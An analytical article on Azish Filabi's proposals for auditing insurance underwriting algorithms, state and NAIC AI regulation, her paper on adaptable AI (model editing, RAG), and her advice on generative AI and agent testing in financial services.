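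Much therefore depends on the auditor, and Duffy does not settle who would appoint or pay it. The proposal resembles the neutral industry bodies that Treviño, Haidt and Filabi wanted for culture surveys, and it has the same problem because companies can put pressure on a body they fund. The Center also has a stake, since its supporters include a research fund named after Securian, a life insurer.

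Filabi and Duffy's best argument against leaving the job to regulators is that regulators cannot approve each of the thousands of possible data factors. This is a good reason to test outputs, but a weaker reason to have a self-regulatory body do the testing, because a state could run the audits itself or hire the auditors.

An insurer can object to outcome targets on the grounds that its job is to price risk, and that even a perfectly accurate system will make different offers to groups with different rates of smoking or heart disease. If the insurer has to close that gap, other customers may pay more. A target based on past rates could also preserve past discrimination. The Society of Actuaries' *From Health Inequities to Societal Bias* makes the similar point that data in general reflects past decisions, which were not necessarily fair.

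The framework addresses both by leaving the benchmark open. Filabi told the legislators that rules could become "too quantitative" and keep the technology's benefits from consumers, and she called the research the beginning of a conversation. That is reasonable for a first proposal, but it postpones the hardest decision. Insurers could also manipulate targets, for example by advertising only to a group's healthiest members to raise the offer rate for that group.

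### What the states have done

Some states were working on the problem before the framework appeared in the NAIC's journal in 2022. Duffy and Filabi (2022) noted in *State Insurance Legislators at the Forefront of Regulating AI* that New York had told insurers in 2019 not to use underwriting criteria unless they could establish that the criteria were not unfairly discriminatory. Colorado passed a law in 2021 that required its commissioner to write rules on algorithms. Later rules overlap with the framework in places, but there is no evidence that it influenced them.

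The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and 24 states had adopted it by October 2025, according to Hilton's *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers* (2025). The bulletin deals mainly with governance, or how companies manage and supervise their systems. Consumer advocates were disappointed that it left out parts of the NAIC's earlier principles on discrimination. Colorado went further with a binding rule, in force since November 2023, that requires life insurers using external consumer data to set up a risk management framework.

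Regulators disagreed about whether to write a model law as well. Colorado's commissioner, Michael Conway, warned that other authorities would step in if they did not write one. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, thought a model law might be premature before regulators understood what companies were doing. Peter Kochenburger, a law professor who represents consumers at the NAIC, replied that people could make that argument about AI indefinitely, because it changes so quickly.

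New York's circular letter of July 2024 treats proxies much as the framework does. Insurers must show that external data does not act as a proxy for a protected class in a way that produces unfair discrimination, and they may estimate class membership statistically if they lack data on it. Filabi and Duffy wanted the same standards for the whole industry, but the state left insurers to set their own thresholds and standards of proof, as Green (2024) reported in *Insurers in the crosshairs over AI*.

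New York also keeps legal responsibility with the insurer. Where possible, insurers should write audit rights into contracts with vendors. These rights give them some of the information Filabi said they lacked, but a small insurer may struggle to get such terms from a large vendor. The NAIC has considered regulating data and model vendors directly, and one of its groups published a draft framework for this in December 2025, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* (2025).

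Connecticut added an annual certification requirement when it adopted the NAIC's bulletin, as Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024) explains. Filabi and Duffy's certification would come before an algorithm went into use.

The NAIC's current project, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, is a common set of questions regulators can ask insurers about their systems. Twelve states began testing it in March 2026, despite heavy criticism from trade groups. It is not a certification program, a rating system or a law, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026). It shares the idea of checking systems already in use, but state regulators do the checking. The NAIC aimed to adopt a final version at its fall 2026 meeting.

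The same NCOIL committee later took a different approach from the 2022 presentation, producing a model act that requires a qualified person, not an algorithm, to make any decision to deny a claim. Trade associations called the act premature and objected to a single approach for every kind of insurance. Its central rule concerns claims, so it would not help an applicant whom an algorithm had turned down for a policy.

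In December 2026, Connecticut proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, Rodriguez (2026) reported in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*. Insurers would also need a way to halt unauthorized actions by AI. California is still gathering information through a survey of insurers about their systems and a public workshop scheduled for 15 December, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). One of the topics is how far insurers should answer for technology they buy from vendors, a question Filabi raised with the legislators in 2022.

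## Wider work on AI governance since 2024

In April 2024 the Maguire Center held an AI ethics summit, where Filabi's panel was still about underwriting. Over the rest of the year she spoke more about AI in general. The American College of Financial Services' *2024 Report to Philanthropic Partners* lists several panels and a keynote to the Investments and Wealth Institute, an association for financial advisers. Generative AI, which produces text and other material on request, had extended her audience beyond insurers that buy underwriting algorithms to any adviser who could open a chatbot in a browser.

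At a panel that September, described in The American College of Financial Services' *AI Ethics in Financial Services* (2024), she said generative AI could bring financial education to people with little access to it. She also questioned whether insurers could fairly use private data that people had not agreed to share. She wanted clear standards for data quality and transparency, and said professionals must answer for their use of AI even where regulation is weak.

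### What "adaptability" means

Filabi's most general work on AI is "Adaptable Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 paper she co-wrote for the Journal on AI Policy and Complex Systems. The American College of Financial Services' public summary, *Adaptable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), outlines the argument but doesn't name her co-authors or include experimental results. It defines adaptability as an AI system's capacity to stay helpful and harmless as society's understanding of those words changes. Filabi and her co-authors consider this necessary for people to keep trusting AI.

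Under this definition, a system can become harmful without changing. For example, a chatbot that helps an insurer's staff assess applicants might have learned from articles written when checking people's social media seemed like a clever way to find risky hobbies. It might keep recommending the practice after most people have come to see it as intrusive.

"Helpful" and "harmless" are part of a common formula for AI behaviour, "helpful, honest, and harmless". *Position* (2025) also argues for an adaptive reading of the formula, but mainly because different applications have different requirements. It proposes an order of priority for when the three aims conflict. Filabi and her co-authors are more concerned with change over time, and their definition leaves out honesty.

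One difficulty is that societies disagree, and their views can get worse. If most people came to accept higher insurance prices for immigrants, a perfectly adaptable system would presumably adopt them too. Somebody has to decide which changes a system should follow, which is one reason it matters who governs it.

### Changing a system after training

The paper groups several lines of research under adaptability. The College's summary lists four without defining them, and researchers use the terms in overlapping ways. These are common meanings, applied to the invented chatbot.

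| Property | Common meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | People can trace how the model's internal workings produce an output | Researchers find the parts of the model behind the social media advice |
| Explainability | People can get an understandable reason for an output | Staff learn that the advice rests on a supposed link between hobbies and early death |
| Steerability | People can shift the model's behaviour in a chosen direction | The developer makes it more protective of privacy in general |
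| Instructibility | The model follows instructions in ordinary language | A manager tells it to stop suggesting social media checks, and it stops |

Grouping them makes some sense because a company needs more than one. A chatbot may follow the manager's instruction in an obvious case but not in an unusual one. Without a way to examine the model, she may not find out until a customer complains.

The authors see promise in two techniques for making such changes. The first is model editing. A language model stores what it learned in training as billions of numbers, or weights, and training it again is slow and expensive. Model editing changes some of the weights directly. In a simplified version of one method, part of the model is a grid of numbers, W, that turns k, the internal representation of a question, into a representation of the answer. To make k produce a new answer, v, an engineer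 adds this to W:

(v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying the new grid by k gives exactly v. But the model uses the same grid for other questions. For a question with representation q, the output moves by (v − Wk) multiplied by kᵀq / kᵀk, which measures how much the two representations overlap. If this ratio is zero, the output doesn't change, and if it is 0.3, the output moves by 30% of (v − Wk). That helps if the other question is the same one in different words, but does damage if it is about something else.

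With retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, the company keeps a library of documents outside the model and doesn't change the model's weights. When someone asks a question, software searches for the most relevant passages and adds them to the question, and the model uses both to write its answer. The company updates the system by replacing a document.

The insurer could add a new rule against social media checks. The search will probably find the rule if an employee asks whether she may look at an applicant's Instagram account, but it may miss it if she asks how to find out which applicants go skydiving, and she may then get the old advice. Even when the search finds the rule, the model may not follow it.

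According to the College's summary, the authors acknowledge that both techniques have limitations, but the summary does not list them. Besides spillover and failed searches, another problem is that an edit to one fact often does not carry over to the facts that follow from it. Both techniques also seem better suited to replacing a fact or a specific rule than to changing a value. This is a serious gap for a theory concerned with how society understands harm, because a new attitude to privacy, for example, could affect thousands of answers and is unlikely to be contained in a single document or small set of weights.

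### The case for public research

Filabi and her co-authors argue that research on adaptability is scattered and gets too little attention. They propose a publicly governed programme to compare methods by how well they work, what they cost and how they affect the system's performance. For example, researchers could give the same chatbot a new privacy rule, once by editing and once by RAG. For each method, they would count how many of 500 test questions the chatbot answered correctly and check whether it had become worse at unrelated work.

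Public money is a reasonable way to pay for such comparisons, because every developer could use the results and no single company would earn much from producing them. The authors go much further. According to The American College of Financial Services, they argue that market pressures have made private industry "fundamentally incapable" of developing AI that the public can trust.

In her foreword to the American College Center for Ethics in Financial Services' *Perspectives on Ethical Leadership Report*, published in 2025, Filabi wrote that the paper highlights "the risks of market-driven development prioritizing profit over safety". This is milder than calling a company fundamentally incapable, because a company can manage a risk.

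The same foreword calls responsible AI essential for "long-term value in business", which would give companies a commercial reason to build it. Both claims could be true if competition makes companies neglect the long term. They could also apply to different companies, though Filabi does not draw that distinction in the foreword. A life insurer, for example, may need a customer's trust for forty years, while a software developer may mostly need to release its next model before a rival does.

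Other writers have made similar arguments for public involvement. Schneier on Security's *Trust Issues* (2024) is more tentative, suggesting that corporate AI will "perhaps" always be exploitative and that the public should invest in alternatives. Public Knowledge's *2024 Public AI White Paper* (2024) calls for public control over AI development and affordable access for everyone to important capabilities, which is much more ambitious than a research programme.

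Markets can also push companies towards safety. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) describes how insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence can put a price on AI risk. If a developer had not tested its system, for instance, an insurer could charge it more for liability cover and a bank could refuse to buy from it. But market pressure works best when the buyer is harmed by the system's mistakes. If an underwriting algorithm wrongly turns down an applicant, most of the harm falls on the applicant, who had no say in the purchase.

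Most people are willing to fly on airliners built by private companies, partly because public authorities certify the aircraft and investigate crashes. So the paper's claim is plausible for companies that face little outside control, but too strong for private industry in general. Public bodies also face pressures, such as elections and budget cuts.

Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, asks what would stop AI development from moving to countries without utility-style regulation. This objection is stronger against heavy regulation than against Filabi's proposal, since companies have no reason to leave a country just because researchers there publish test results.

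### Public governance and self-regulation

A few years earlier, Filabi and Duffy had proposed an independent self-regulatory body to oversee the certification and audit of underwriting algorithms. The two proposals are compatible because they cover different systems and involve different work. An underwriting algorithm makes one kind of decision, insurers can compare its predictions with actual deaths, and state regulators already have authority over the insurer. A general chatbot may write a poem and then advise someone on her pension, so it is much harder to say what a regulator should measure. The proposal in the adaptability paper is for public research, while the insurance framework is for checking products.

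The reasons behind them are harder to reconcile. Vendors of underwriting software also face competition and deadlines. If market pressure prevents private developers from building AI that people can trust, it is odd to let these vendors certify their own algorithms, even with an independent audit later.

Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* explains why neither government nor industry is an easy choice to regulate AI. Governments have limited access to the technical knowledge inside AI companies, but if regulation is left to industry, private companies choose values for everyone else. The insurance framework mainly addresses governments' lack of knowledge, while the adaptability paper seems to focus more on who chooses the values.

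Finance already has a compromise between the two in FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. Filabi does not seem to have explained publicly how her proposals fit together. In an interview for Rupe's *AI and ethics* (2025), she described the insurance framework as "audits, testing and certification" and did not mention a self-regulatory body. This omission is only weak evidence that she has dropped the idea, because the magazine interview was short.

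### Advice to financial advisers

Most of the interview was practical. Filabi told advisers not to put client information into an AI tool unless they are certain where the data will go and that it is protected. Eric Ludwig, who directs The College's retirement income center, told Rupe that the information could become part of the model and that someone else might later extract it. Financial Planning's *How data security and stress-testing can build AI trust* (2026) warns that even some paid chatbots lack the privacy controls of the versions sold to companies.

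Filabi's other main point was about accuracy. Advisers owe clients a duty of care, which she took to mean knowing the subject and making sure the information they give is right. Generative AI makes this harder because it is "stochastic", meaning that, unlike a calculator, it can give different answers to the same question.

She cited a New York court case in which an expert witness had used a generative AI tool to help value a mutual fund over time. The court ran the calculation through the same tool, got different answers, and did not accept the evidence. Repeating a question is an easy way to find a problem, but two matching answers can both be wrong. An adviser in the same position would do better to get the fund's prices and calculate the return in a spreadsheet.

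This advice is fairly standard. Manganaro (2025), in *9 Questions Financial Advisors Should Ask When Using AI*, reported that the CFP Board, which certifies financial planners, had also told them to verify accuracy and protect confidentiality.

Whether advisers should tell clients about AI is less settled. Ludwig's "gut feeling" was that they have no obligation to, and he compared AI to a spell-checker. The comparison works for an email but not very well for a tool that helps choose an investment. Filabi listed transparency among her concerns in her 2024 keynote, according to The American College of Financial Services' *Azish Filabi Highlights Ethical Risks of AI in Financial Services* (2024), but the account does not include a rule on disclosure.

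### The bar association and the executive forums

Filabi was also nominated to co-chair a subcommittee of the New York City Bar Association's Presidential Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, according to her College biography. In 2024 she chaired a panel on AI in commerce and banking at the association's Artificial Intelligence Institute. She has also appeared on two of the association's podcasts, one about AI in insurance.

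In another episode, from late 2025, she and other experts discussed how assessments, reviews and audits of AI differ. The American College of Financial Services' *Methodologies for AI Assessments, Reviews, and Audits* (2025) reports that they compared approaches in the United States, the European Union, Canada and the United Kingdom, using examples such as fraud prevention and export controls. It does not include their definitions of the three terms.

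Accounting shows why the words matter. In a review of a company's accounts, an accountant mainly asks questions and looks for figures that seem odd, and gives limited assurance. An audit involves more testing and gives more assurance. "Assessment" is a looser word that could cover a company's own checklist. If a bank buys an AI system because the vendor says it passed an "audit", the bank needs to know who tested the system, against what standard, and whether they saw more than the vendor's paperwork.

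The Maguire Center also brings together executives who make such decisions. Its annual forum in January 2025 used a case study on responsible AI, and participants included executives from State Farm, Northwestern Mutual and Nationwide Financial. Participants agreed that good governance inside companies is key to catching AI risks before they affect people. They also favoured caution about using social media data in life underwriting, because it may be inaccurate and open to biased interpretation.

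A month later, the Center held a roundtable for general counsels and for chief risk, compliance and technology officers. According to the American College Center for Ethics in Financial Services, the participants helped shape a playbook for AI governance and got first access to it. By December 2025 the Center was running a series of Responsible AI Executive Forums, with exclusive invitations for its corporate supporters. Private meetings probably make executives more candid about their problems, but they also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the companies did anything differently afterwards. They differ greatly from the public governance that the adaptability paper recommends.

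### AI agents and advanced AI

In March 2026, Filabi spoke at a conference in Miami Beach about AI agents, which pursue a goal through a series of steps instead of answering one question at a time. Regulators have wanted companies to be able to audit all their systems, but Filabi said she fears "that it's no longer enough" for agents, Financial Planning reported. She compared current testing to a crash test in perfect conditions with no dummy in the car, and urged companies to test agents under worse conditions.

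If an agent can buy and sell investments for a client, a company could test it with a missing share price, two contradictory instructions, or an email from someone pretending to be the client. An audit of past trades might catch the same failures, but only after the client had lost money. Filabi's earlier framework already included checks before use, so this focus on testing is more a change of emphasis than a reversal.

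She has also continued to argue for human review, but she does not appear to have taken a public position on whether much more capable AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. At the January 2025 forum, an academic led a thought experiment about the risks of AI surpassing human decision-making. The Center's report does not name the academic, and Filabi was one of four academics taking part.
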